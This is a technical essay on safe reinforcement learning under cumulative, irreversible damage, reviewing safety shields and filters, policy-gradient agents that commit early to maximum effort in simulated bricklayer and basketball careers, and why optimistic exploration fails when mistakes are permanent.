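The machine runs for 20 periods and fails at 5 units of damage. If the damage counter reads 3 and the agent proposes hard running, the shield allows it, because damage would rise only to 4 and gentle running can keep it there. If the agent proposes hard running again in the next period, the shield substitutes gentle running, because hard running would raise damage to 5.

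An agent that proposes hard running in all 20 periods therefore gets four hard periods and sixteen gentle ones, for a return of 44. It earns as much as any plan that preserves the machine, without learning anything.

A shield that cannot read the damage counter can still make the same decisions if the machine is new and each hard period adds exactly 1 unit, because it can count the hard periods itself. But if the owner bought the machine second-hand, it might have started with anywhere from 0 to 3 units of damage. The first hard period is safe in every case. The second would break a machine that started at 3, so a shield that must prevent every failure has to block it. Each machine then earns 41, although one that started undamaged could safely have earned 44.

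A shield also loses information if it keeps no record of past actions. A shield with only a clock can allow hard running in the first four periods, because damage on a new machine cannot exceed 3 before the fourth. An agent that runs gently in those periods cannot run hard later. Without a clock either, damage might be 4 at any time, so the shield has to ban hard running altogether, and the return falls to 40.

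### When a filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the return an agent can attain. They start with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter, and define the safe set as every state from which the agent can avoid them forever. For the machine, these are damage levels 0 to 4. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is in the safe set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

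Their theorem has three parts:

- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges when the filter is part of the environment.
- A policy within ε of the best value in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's value when it runs with the same filter.

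The third part holds because a perfect filter makes every policy safe but does not alter policies that are already safe. The agent can therefore still carry out any safe policy, including the best one.

The comparison is with the best safe policy rather than the highest possible return, because the filter rules out the plan that earns 45 by breaking the machine in its last period. The agent also needs the same filter after training. An agent that always proposes running the machine hard earns 44 with the filter and 15 without it.

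The theorem assumes that the filter has access to the true state and that engineers know the safe set exactly. It also assumes that every training episode starts in that set and that the rules of the environment don't change over time. The bricklayer's recovery depends on his age, so age would have to be part of the state to meet the last assumption.

A filter allows failures if its safe set is too large and may block the best policy if the set is too small. Hidden damage forces a choice between these errors, although no method can do better with the same information than a filter that uses the full history. On the second-hand machine, the filter earns 41, the most that any plan safe for all four possible starting damage levels can earn. Knowing the starting level would add up to 3 to that total.

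The theorem also doesn't help an algorithm that settles on a poor policy. Maass and Janzen's agents with fixed shares completed every career but usually still learned to start at maximum effort.

### A simulated car that can always stop

Oh and colleagues tested filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In Goal, a car drives to a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as possible while staying inside a wall.

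They compared two filters. The value-based filter uses a neural network to judge whether the car is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action if the car reaches a known safe state within a fixed number of steps. A stopped car is safe in these tasks, so the rollout-based filter can guarantee safety even when its fallback policy is imperfect.

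The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC). For comparison, Oh and colleagues also ran constrained policy optimization (CPO) and SAC without a filter, ending each episode of the latter at the first violation. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filters reached nearly the same return as plain SAC, and CPO needed much more training to catch up. On Circle, the rollout-based filter earned the highest return and learned fastest. Oh and colleagues suggest that this filter prevented unproductive collisions with the wall.

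These results fit the theorem but don't test its claim about the optimum, because the best safe return on these tasks is unknown. The count of zero collisions also covers only the training of the driving policy. It leaves out any collisions from earlier, when Oh and colleagues trained the networks for the filters in a simulator.

For cumulative damage, the closest equivalent of stopping is to run the system gently. This prevents further wear, but the filter still needs the current damage level to determine when to switch to gentle running. The safe set is also hard to calculate exactly, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables.

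### A shield the bricklayer could use

The work-share rule, which ended the bricklayers' careers, is much easier to enforce than a damage limit. A shield needs only the 15% threshold and a record of the agent's past shares. Each year it can calculate the smallest share of block laying that keeps the five-year average at 15%, and raise the agent's choice to that minimum if necessary.

The two bricklayers compared earlier both planned 10% block laying in their fifth year. The one who would have kept his job needs only 5%, so the shield doesn't change his plan. The one who would have lost his job needs 25%, so the shield raises his share to 25%. The required share never exceeds 75%, so a safe choice always exists.

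With this shield, any agent would satisfy the rule from its first training career and could still divide its time in any way the rule allows. Maass and Janzen did not test such a shield. It would restrict the agent less than their fixed shares do, but it would not prevent the agent from working too hard.

### Learning a shield from catastrophes

When engineers don't know which actions are unsafe, an agent can learn them from its own mistakes. In ShieldPPO, a method by Shperberg and colleagues, the agent's first catastrophic use of an action in a given state is recorded in a table, and that action is masked whenever the same state occurs again.

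They tested it in LavaGrid, a small grid in which the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. The agent cannot see the lava directly, but an indicator identifies the current arrangement. About 94% of episodes have no lava.

ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best policy. Plain PPO usually learned to stay still, probably because moving had repeatedly led to large penalties. A risk-averse method also almost never moved, so it made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO. Ten agents learned about ten times faster when they shared one table than when each had its own.

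The method requires someone to identify the action that caused the catastrophe. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe. The mistake is the action that leads into the chain, possibly long before any visible harm. Accepting the two-period rush job when the machine is at damage 3 is such a mistake, because the job can't be interrupted.

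The method requires discrete states, a table small enough to store, and a correct label for each action the agent takes. The paper suggests that engineers could obtain these labels by running a simulator backwards from a failure, or that experts could provide them by investigating accidents.

If the damage counter were visible, a single failure would put "hard running at damage 4" in the table, and no other machine of the same type would fail that way. When the counter is hidden, all damage levels look the same, so a table based on observations alone would ban hard running after the first failure, even on a new machine.

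### One limit for two wear rates

Sharing a table also assumes that the same action is unsafe for every agent. Suppose robust machines take 0.5 units of damage per hard period and fragile ones take 2. Both fail at 5 units, so a robust machine can safely run hard nine times and a fragile one only twice. The agent uses all its permitted hard periods first and then runs the machine gently.

| Limit on hard periods | Return, robust machine | Return, fragile machine |
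|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 45 | 9 (fails in period 3) |
| 9 | 49 | 9 (fails in period 3) |

A limit of two protects every machine but reduces a robust machine's return by 7 units. A limit of nine suits robust machines but destroys all the fragile ones. The compromise of five is worse than either, because it still destroys the fragile machines and restricts the robust ones.

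An owner who cares only about average return might accept the failures. If a fraction p of the machines are fragile, a limit of nine gives an average return of 49 − 40p, which exceeds 42 when p is below 17.5%. At 10%, the average is 45.

The strict limit requires no damage sensor. In his later study, Maass reports that agents do not need a damage signal where a work rule already caps their exposure. But a cap that protects every machine has to be low enough for the most fragile one. Safely allowing sturdier machines more exposure requires estimating how quickly each machine wears.

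### Adapting the shield to hidden dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for robots that face different gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia in each episode and do not observe these values. During the episode, the shield infers the effect of these values from transitions, which are records of a state, an action and the next state.

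It uses a function encoder, which combines several neural networks g_1, …, g_k to predict the next state:

predicted next state = b_1 · g_1(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a)

Kwon and colleagues train the networks on 1,000 episodes with different hidden parameters. During a new episode, the networks stay fixed, and the shield fits only the coefficients b to the observed transitions by least squares. The policy also receives these coefficients. For a machine with a visible damage counter, a single function that equals 1 in hard periods and 0 in gentle ones would be enough, and its coefficient would be the wear rate.

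Predictions can be wrong, so the shield adds a margin using conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on the next one. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the bound Γ is the 98th smallest error. If all orderings of the errors are equally likely, the next error is within Γ at least 98% of the time. A learning robot changes its behaviour, which breaks this assumption, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the bound.

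The shield acts in several steps:

1. If the robot is far from any hazard, the policy acts without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the function encoder predicts where each would lead.
3. The shield subtracts 2Γ from each predicted safety margin, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong.
4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that remain safe. If none does, it takes the one with the highest score.

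If a robot's predicted position is 0.3 outside the danger zone, the action passes with Γ = 0.1 but fails with Γ = 0.2.

If the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

where ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With δ at 2%, this gives 2% if a safe action always exists and 11.8% if none exists at one step in ten. The guarantee is weak for irreversible failure. If a worker had an independent 2% chance of a career-ending failure each year, only about 37% of 49-year careers would reach the end.

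### Mixed results

Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per method. The baseline was reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), a Lagrangian method, which was given the true hidden parameters. Their own method, which was not given these parameters, combined the shield with a training term that discourages actions with high expected future cost. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps.

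| Robot and task | RCPO | Shield, 10 proposed actions | Shield, 50 proposed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Point, Button | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| Point, Push | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Point, Circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Car, Goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| Car, Button | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Car, Push | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Car, Circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

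The unsafe share fell on four of the eight tasks with 10 proposed actions, on two with 20, and on seven with 50. With 50, the return also fell on six tasks. These figures do not support the consistently lower violation rates that Kwon and colleagues report in their main comparison. They attribute the lack of a pattern to random sampling and prediction errors.

The largest improvement came with PPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot's Circle task, where the unsafe share fell from 13.4% to 2.4% with 10 proposed actions. The training term alone reduced it to 2.2%, so the shield does not explain that gain. The combined method increased running time by 5% to 45%.

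### What the adaptive shield would need to see

In these tasks, the robot observes its position and nearby obstacles, but not its friction or mass. It can still observe the effects of these hidden parameters and calculate whether a predicted state is unsafe. If wear is hidden, the recorded transitions do not show how damage changes, so the shield cannot fit a wear rate to them.

Kwon and colleagues use the first 100 steps of each episode to collect prediction errors and apply no conformal margin during that time, but a fragile machine could fail in its third period. Their shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, too few to reject an uninterruptible job of three hard periods before it starts.

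Even with a damage sensor, the shield can learn the wear rate only by allowing some wear. Maass proves that, in his model, the observable difference between two levels of wear resistance grows only in proportion to the wear that has already occurred, so no learning algorithm can tell them apart before there is some wear.

Suppose the owner measures damage with an error of up to 1 unit. After one hard period, a reading of 1.2 could come from either a robust or a fragile machine. After two, readings fall between 0 and 2 for robust machines and between 3 and 5 for fragile ones, so the owner can tell them apart. But by then, a fragile machine has reached damage 4 and cannot safely run hard again.

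The shield can still use this information by starting with a limit of two and raising it to nine for robust machines. Both types then earn their best safe returns, 42 and 49. This works because two hard periods are safe for both types and enough to distinguish them. If the sensor registered nothing below a damage of 4.5, the shield would have to keep the limit at two. If some machines accumulated 5 units of damage per hard period, the first test would break them.

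## Why the first updates favour maximum effort

With fixed shares, every bricklayer reached 65, but most of them started work at full effort. In eight of ten runs, Maass and Janzen's agents learned almost the same plan, with maximum effort at age 16 and then a steady decline to 0.22 by age 60. In this early-maximum policy, M, the hidden quantity that falls as tissue is lost, ended at 0.523 and varied by only 0.001 between runs. The dynamic-programming reference keeps effort low from the start and ends with M at 0.794. (Whether the early-maximum policy also earns less is a separate question.)

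### The argument in five steps

Maass and Janzen explain the high early effort as follows:

1. Extra effort raises pay in the same year.
2. A career starts with no damage, so nothing holds pay down yet.
3. The damage from a hard first year reduces pay only later.
4. An untrained agent's average first update therefore raises its first-year effort.
5. More careers then start hard, and later updates strengthen the habit until every career starts at the maximum.

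The first three steps follow from the simulator's formulas. The fourth also requires the first-year gain to exceed the later loss, which is not true of every cumulative-damage problem. On the twenty-period machine, for example, the average first update of an agent that chooses by coin toss favours gentle running.

### Proposition 1 and the critical horizon

Maass and Janzen compare the gain and the loss in a much simpler model. At each step the agent chooses a low effort e_L or a high effort e_H, and

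D_{t+1} = min(1, D_t + κ · e_t), reward = e_t^β · (1 − D_t)²

Here κ is the damage per unit of effort, and β sets how pay rises with effort (0.6 for the bricklayer). The model has only one activity, no recovery and no M.

The agent learns a single number, θ. It chooses high effort at D = 0 with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and tosses a fair coin at any other level of damage. Since even low effort does some damage, θ affects only the first step. The expected policy-gradient update is proportional to

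σ(θ) · (1 − σ(θ)) · [Q(high) − Q(low)]

where Q is the expected return after each first action. Training starts at θ = 0, where the first two factors multiply to 1/4, so the sign of the update depends on the bracket.

High effort earns e_H^β − e_L^β more in the first step. It also leaves damage higher by κ(e_H − e_L) in every later step. An extra unit of damage lowers (1 − D)² by at most 2, and an undamaged agent that tosses a coin earns ē = (e_H^β + e_L^β)/2 per step on average. The total later loss is therefore at most

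2 · (H − 1) · κ · ē · (e_H − e_L)

Proposition 1 states that the average first update favours high effort whenever the first-step gain exceeds this amount. Solving for H gives the critical horizon:

H* = 1 + (e_H^β − e_L^β) / (2 · κ · ē · (e_H − e_L))

For the bricklayer, Maass and Janzen use efforts of 0.05 and 1 and a damage rate of 0.075. High effort then gains 0.834 in the first year and loses at most 0.083 in each later year. Ten years of these losses can't outweigh the gain, and H* is 11.0. The paper gives 10.8 because it uses 0.178 for 0.05^0.6 instead of the correct value, 0.166.

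The shortest careers in the experiments lasted 13 years, so the proposition covers none of them. Maass and Janzen acknowledge this and point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### The exact difference

The model is simple enough to calculate the difference itself instead of a bound. The bound charges every later year at the steepest rate, but an extra unit of damage costs less once damage has already reduced pay. Until damage reaches 1, the exact difference Q(high) − Q(low) is

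(e_H^β − e_L^β) − 2 · κ · ē · (e_H − e_L) · (H − 1) · [1 − κ · H · (e_H + e_L)/4]

With κ = 0.075, this is +0.01 for a 15-year career and −0.02 for a 16-year one. More years can only add to the loss, so the average first update favours low effort in every career of 16 years or more.

The rate of 0.075 also looks wrong. Maass and Janzen obtain it by multiplying 0.083 by a load of 0.9, but 0.9 is the hazard score for block laying. In their damage formula, the load is 0.3525 times that score, which gives a rate of 0.0263. H* then rises to 29.6, and the exact difference first becomes negative at 41 years.

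The table gives the exact difference for each of the four training horizons. These figures are calculated from the published formulas, and Maass and Janzen do not report them.

| Training horizon | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.0263 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 years | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| 20 years | −0.12 | +0.36 |
| 30 years | −0.21 | +0.16 |
| 49 years | −0.21 | −0.09 |

At the higher rate, the model predicts high early effort only for 13-year careers. At the lower rate, it also predicts high early effort for 20- and 30-year careers. The model does not predict what happened in the main experiment, where careers lasted 49 years, at either rate.

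### Silent damage and recovery

In the minimal model, pay starts to fall with the first unit of damage. The bricklayer's pay stays full until D reaches 0.30, so early damage might cost him less. Replacing (1 − D)² with his actual capacity factor, at κ = 0.0263, raises the difference to about +0.81 for 20 years and +0.57 for 30, but lowers it to about −0.15 for 49.

Damage that is hidden at first still lowers pay later. A hard first year adds as much extra damage as 1.8 average years of coin tossing, so every later fall in pay comes 1.8 years earlier. The coin-tossing agent's pay has nearly reached zero by year 49. If pay has fallen to zero by the end of the career, the agent in effect loses 1.8 years at full capacity, which pay an average of 0.58 each. It therefore loses about 1.05 to gain 0.83, whatever the shape of the decline.

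Recovery changes this result, because a 16-year-old in the simulator can recover from up to 0.0192 of damage a year. A coin-tossing bricklayer with a body-mass index of 22 adds only 0.0138 a year on average, even if he does nothing but lay blocks, and recovery keeps pace with new damage until he is about 30. The damage from a hard first year therefore usually heals long before it can affect his pay. However, M stays about 0.013 lower, which makes later work roughly 1% more damaging.

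When damage is silent and can heal, a hard first year has almost no downside for an untrained agent. This explains the fourth step better than Proposition 1 does, but it relies on healing, which Maass and Janzen's definition of the problem excludes.

The fifth step also conflicts with Maass and Janzen's minimal model. They write that later updates receive a stronger signal in the same direction, but in the model each update in favour of high effort is weaker than the last. This is because Q(high) − Q(low) does not depend on θ, while σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. This product is 0.25 when the probability of high effort is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. In the full simulator, later behaviour also changes during training, so the habit might reinforce itself there, but the proposition doesn't show this.

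### What the ten runs show

All eight runs that ended in the early-maximum policy reached maximum first-year effort within 10,000 training steps, which is 1% of training and about 200 careers, or five PPO batches. PPO's limit on each round of updating would not prevent such a fast change. The full effort schedule took about 100,000 steps to settle.

This is good evidence that the agents commit early, but it can't show that the first update decides the outcome, because several rounds of updating had already happened by then.

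The other two runs had low first-year effort, 0.18 in run 4 and 0.35 in run 7. In run 4, effort rose and then fell over the career, and M ended at 0.64. Run 7 ended at 0.825, above the reference. Maass and Janzen attribute both exceptions to first updates that happened not to push effort to the maximum. But they report that run 7 reached its low-effort policy after its reward collapsed midway through training, which the first update does not explain.

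### Training on shorter careers

Maass and Janzen repeated the experiment with training careers of 13, 20 and 30 years, and tested every agent over the full 49 years. At each length, six to eight of the ten runs ended in the early-maximum policy, again with M at 0.523. They argue that a policy learned from late consequences would change with training length. Since this one did not, they conclude that the agents commit to it at the first step.

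The results may be too similar for that explanation. An agent trained on 13-year careers never works past age 29. At that age, even a bricklayer with a body-mass index of 25 who only lays blocks, at full effort, earns full pay. The agent therefore never loses pay during training and has no reason to learn to reduce its effort. Yet its effort schedule matches that of an agent trained on 49-year careers, including the decline to 0.22 at age 60, an age it never reached in training.

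One possible explanation is that the shorter horizons did not take effect, because Maass and Janzen list the age limit among the checks they switched off during training. Another is that the simulator itself lowers effort as damage grows. Checking the length of the training careers in the code would show whether the first explanation is right. Until someone checks this, the experiment is weak evidence for commitment at the first step.

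### Starting at low effort

If the first updates decide the outcome, an agent that starts with low effort should be more likely to keep it. Maass and Janzen tested this by setting the network's initial effort to about 0.20, close to the reference's. Before running the test, they registered that six or more escapes from the early-maximum policy out of ten would confirm their account, four or five would be inconclusive, and three or fewer would falsify it.

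They counted four escapes, compared with two in the original runs.

| Run | Effort at 16 | Effort at 30 | Effort at 60 | Final M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.846 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.777 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.538 |
| Other six | 1.00 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.521–0.525 |

An increase from two escapes to four could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.63). The count also relies on a lenient definition of escape. Runs 0 and 9 both start at maximum effort and count as escapes only because their effort does not decline steadily afterwards. Run 0 is otherwise almost identical to the six runs that did not escape.

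The explanation concerns effort in the first year, and by that measure only runs 4 and 7 escaped. The same two runs, with the same random seeds, had escaped without the low start, so changing the starting effort made no visible difference to how many agents used maximum effort in the first year. Two escapes would also have falsified the explanation, although the registered rule used the broader definition of escape.

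The six runs that did not escape had returned to the early-maximum policy within 10,000 gradient updates. An agent that starts at an effort of 0.20 has to pass through every level in between to reach 1.00, so the average update must favour more effort over most of that range. A single unlucky update cannot explain a shift that large.

One reason is that, under the pay formula, extra effort adds more pay when the agent starts low. At effort e, pay rises at a rate of 0.6 · e^(−0.4) per unit of effort, which is 1.14 at an effort of 0.20, 0.79 at 0.50 and 0.60 at 1.00. The network's output function counteracts this, because it responds less to changes in its input when the output is near 0.20 than when it is near 0.50. Together, the two effects make the initial pull on the output about 8% weaker from a start at 0.20 than from one at 0.50.

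Maass and Janzen similarly conclude that a better starting point is not enough and that a remedy has to make the early-maximum policy less attractive. But this conclusion also weakens their explanation, because if agents reach maximum effort from a low start too, a steady incentive during training matters more than the first update.

### The basketball player

In the basketball simulation, only four of ten runs ended in the early-maximum policy. M ended at 0.614 in those four runs, compared with 0.764 for the reference. Of the other six, three ended near 0.71 and three near 0.85.

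Maass and Janzen put H* for the 20-season basketball career between about 6 and 14 seasons, depending on which of two kinds of damage they consider. They say the weaker pull fits the theory because the career is longer than H*. By that reasoning, the pull should be even weaker for the bricklayer, whose 49-year career is more than four times his H* of 11 years, compared with at most about three and a half times for basketball. But the bricklayer's agents settled on early maximum effort twice as often as the basketball agents. With ten runs each, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

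The exact calculation doesn't explain the difference between the two careers either. At basketball's main damage rate of 0.055, the minimal model still slightly favours a hard first season at H = 20, by about 0.01. For the bricklayer's 49 years, it favours a gentle first year at both damage rates. The model therefore predicts a stronger pull toward maximum effort in basketball, but the observed pull was weaker there.

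Training on 7, 10, 15 and 20 seasons gave final values of M of 0.614, 0.614, 0.648 and 0.615 for the early-maximum policy. The single irregular result at 15 doesn't establish a boundary, because M returns to its usual value at 20 seasons, which is further above the upper estimate of H*. Maass and Janzen treat the result at 15 as confirmation of H* because 15 is the first whole number of seasons above that estimate.

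### Locking in by chance

An agent can also settle on a worse action by chance. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) use the committal rate to measure how easily this happens. Suppose the agent keeps drawing the same action, and let π_t be that action's probability after t draws. The committal rate is the largest α for which 1 − π_t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α.

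An agent may repeat one action forever if its committal rate for that action is above 1. If the probability of drawing any other action at step t is 1/(t + 1), a rate of 1, the chance of never doing so in n steps is 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero, so the agent will eventually try another action. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², a rate of 2, the chance of never trying another action stays above one half. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm certain to find the best action must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse action.

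Plain policy gradient with the usual softmax policy has a rate of 1. Natural policy gradient, a faster variant, has an infinite rate. The natural method divides the reward of the drawn action by that action's probability and adds the result to the action's score. For example, two actions might have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and equal starting probabilities. With a step size of 1, drawing the worse action first raises that action's probability to 0.83, and drawing it again raises it to 0.93. From the start, the agent has about a 36% chance of drawing only the worse action forever.

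Mei and colleagues describe PPO as based on natural policy gradient and use this to explain why PPO's results vary so much with the random seed. Their proofs assume noise-free rewards and do not cover PPO's clipped objective.

The theory suggests running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each bricklayer run has a 20% chance of staying at low effort, 14 independent runs give a 95% chance that at least one will. The engineer would still need a measure that ranks a low-effort run above the others.

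Chance alone does not explain the bricklayers' results well, however. It should lead some agents to commit to high effort and others to low effort, but eight of ten chose the maximum, and eight of ten did so again from a low start. Chance more plausibly explains runs 4 and 7, which stayed low in both experiments.

Subtracting a baseline helps against such accidents. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if it subtracts the current policy's average reward and uses suitable step sizes. In the two-action example, that average is 0.9 at first, so drawing the worse action lowers its probability. The estimates still have unbounded variance, so the paper concludes that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive. But subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so it won't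 prevent a hard first year if the average update favours one.

### Slow escapes

An algorithm that is certain to find the best policy may still take too long. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that plain softmax policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, provided no two actions have the same average reward. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) calls the same method's exploration "weak". The 2025 proof covers only one-step problems and doesn't bound how long the method takes, so it doesn't show that the roughly 20,000 careers Maass and Janzen's agents trained on would be enough.

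Guarantees over a limited time require small steps. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that the total loss from choosing worse actions grows only slowly if the step size is small enough. The permitted step shrinks with the square of the gap between the best action and the next best, so a gap ten times smaller can require steps a hundred times smaller. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) constructs a problem in which larger steps cause losses that grow in proportion to time, so this dependence is not just a weakness of the proof.

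Escape can be slow even without sampling noise. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows this with three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Its average reward is 0.149, so both good actions have a large advantage. But each action's score grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second best. The second-best action's score therefore grows more than four times as fast. Plain policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape.

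Their remedy gives less weight to rare actions with below-average rewards, because these actions make the one the agent currently favours look good by comparison, even when it is mediocre. With this change, the agent escapes from the mediocre action much faster, but the proof does not extend to networks that share parameters between states, as the bricklayer's does. For the bricklayer, the same difficulty would arise once nearly every career starts at maximum effort, because the agent would then have few gentle starts to learn from.

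### When one easy year is not enough

Working gently in the first year may also bring little benefit if the agent works hard in every other year. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) shows how this can trap policy gradient when the agent can't observe the full state. In the paper's example, a system is on the left or the right, and the agent can't tell which. The penalty is 2 for changing sides, 1 per step for staying on the left, and 0 for staying on the right. The discount factor is 0.8.

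An agent that starts on the left and always chooses left incurs a total cost of 5. If it chooses right once and then returns to left, the total rises to 6.8. The total is 5.84 after two successive choices of right and 5.07 after three, and it drops below 5 only after four, to 4.46. Always choosing right would reduce it to 2. Near the always-left policy, however, an independent second choice of right is so rare that it has almost no effect on the gradient, so the updates keep the agent on the left.

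DeWeese and Qu instead draw a whole decision rule and keep it for k steps before drawing another, so the agent experiences the effect of a sustained change. For the bricklayer, this could mean comparing ten consecutive years of low effort with ten of high effort. Maass and Janzen did not test such a method, which would help only if sustained low effort increased total pay.

### Training the last years first

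In Proposition 1, the value of working hard in the first year is calculated as if the agent will choose its actions uniformly at random for the rest of its career. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) identifies this as a general weakness of training all steps at once. If the later steps are poorly trained, the early ones receive misleading updates.

If later choices are made by coin toss, running the machine gently in the first period is worth about 4 more than running it hard. Both are worth 45 if later choices are the best possible. The early preference for gentle running therefore comes entirely from poor decisions later.

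Klein and colleagues train the last step first, then work back to the start. This is the same order as dynamic programming, but they learn each step by policy gradient. In their analysis, the upper bound on the training needed grows with H³, compared with H⁵ when all steps train together. Because these are only upper bounds, the method may not be faster for a particular career.

To apply it to the bricklayer, an engineer would have to start simulated careers at age 64, then 63 and so on down to 16, with a range of values for D and M. The experiment would also test the early-commitment explanation. By the time the agent learned how hard to work at 16, it would already have learned what to do at every later age. If it still chose maximum effort, poor training on the later years could not be the cause.

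## Exploring when damage cannot be undone

In these experiments, recovery can mean either that the agent abandons a bad policy during training or that a body regains what it has lost. Physical recovery matters more to a worker, because he has only one body.

### How the bricklayer loses tissue

The bricklayer's preservation variable M changes each year by

M_{t+1} = M_t − 0.075 · shear · a(M_t) · f(age)

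Shear is 0.2 times the sum of share × effort × hazard over the seven activities, where a hazard of 90 again enters as 0.9. The age factor f is 1 up to age 45 and then rises steadily to 1.5 at 65. The remaining factor is the acceleration below 0.6:

a(M) = 1 if M ≥ 0.6, otherwise 1 + 3(0.6 − M)

The formula has no recovery term, so rest can stop the loss but cannot reverse it, whether M is 0.95 or 0.5.

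Maass and Janzen chose the constant 0.075 so that a bricklayer who spends 70% of his time laying blocks, at 70% effort, ends his career with M near 0.65. The formula gives 0.64 for the block laying alone.

A low M also makes D grow faster. At the early-maximum policy's final M of 0.523, the same work adds 49% more to D than it would in an undamaged knee, compared with 17% more at the reference's 0.794. A long rest can lower D, but the knee stays more vulnerable.

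### A cascade that barely ran

Maass and Janzen attribute the gap between the trained agents and the reference to a "degradation cascade", in which early maximum effort pushes M below 0.6 and the loss then accelerates irreversibly.

On the reported numbers, the cascade accounts for only about 3% of the 0.271 gap in M between the trained agents and the reference. At the final M of 0.523, the acceleration factor is 1 + 3 × 0.077, or about 1.23, so tissue loss was about 23% faster at the end of the career than it would have been above the threshold. The difference was smaller in earlier years. Without the acceleration, the same work would have left M at about 0.531, which is only 0.008 higher. Nearly all of the gap exists because the trained agents did more work that wore down tissue.

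In basketball, the cascade never started. M cannot rise, and it ended at 0.614 under the early-maximum policy and higher in the other runs, so it never fell below the threshold of 0.6. The gap to the reference was still 0.150. Maass and Janzen had predicted that the early-maximum policy would take M below the threshold. They write that all their predictions held qualitatively, but this part of the prediction failed in basketball.

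They also state that the gap vanishes without the acceleration, but they give no figures for a test without it. The acceleration has almost no effect on the careers they reported, so removing it could close the gap only by changing how the trained agents or the reference work.

The acceleration matters much more for a bricklayer who lays blocks full-time at full effort. His M falls below 0.6 at about age 46 and ends near 0.07, compared with 0.27 without the acceleration. Even below 0.6, he can't regain lost tissue but can stop losing more by resting, because the factor multiplies the current year's load, and a year of rest has no load. At an M of 0.523, working 19% less would cancel the acceleration.

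### Why optimism fails with traps

To learn, an agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Many algorithms encourage this through optimism, which means valuing an untried action as highly as the evidence allows. The agent then tries the action, and if the result is poor, it lowers its estimate and tries something else.

Researchers usually judge such algorithms by regret, the reward that a good reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Suppose a bad action reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, and the agent tries it ten times before giving up on it. Its regret is 10, which averages 0.001 per step over 10,000 steps. Early mistakes therefore matter less as the agent continues.

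This reasoning fails if one mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that chooses wrongly at the start loses 9,999 in reward over 10,000 steps. It discovers the mistake immediately but can no longer correct it. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected regret than a coin toss, which loses about half the possible reward on average.

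Most guarantees in learning theory do not address irreversible damage. Some assume periodic resets, and others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A third group compares the agent only with the best it could still do after its mistakes, so an agent permanently trapped in a terrible state counts as performing perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

Cumulative damage makes optimism more misleading because the first harmful actions appear to do no harm. Maass notes that many methods for safe exploration combine optimism about reward with pessimism about untried costs, and learn an unknown limit by approaching it. But when wear is permanent, approaching the limit uses up the margin the agent is meant to protect.

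### A bandit with a trapped arm

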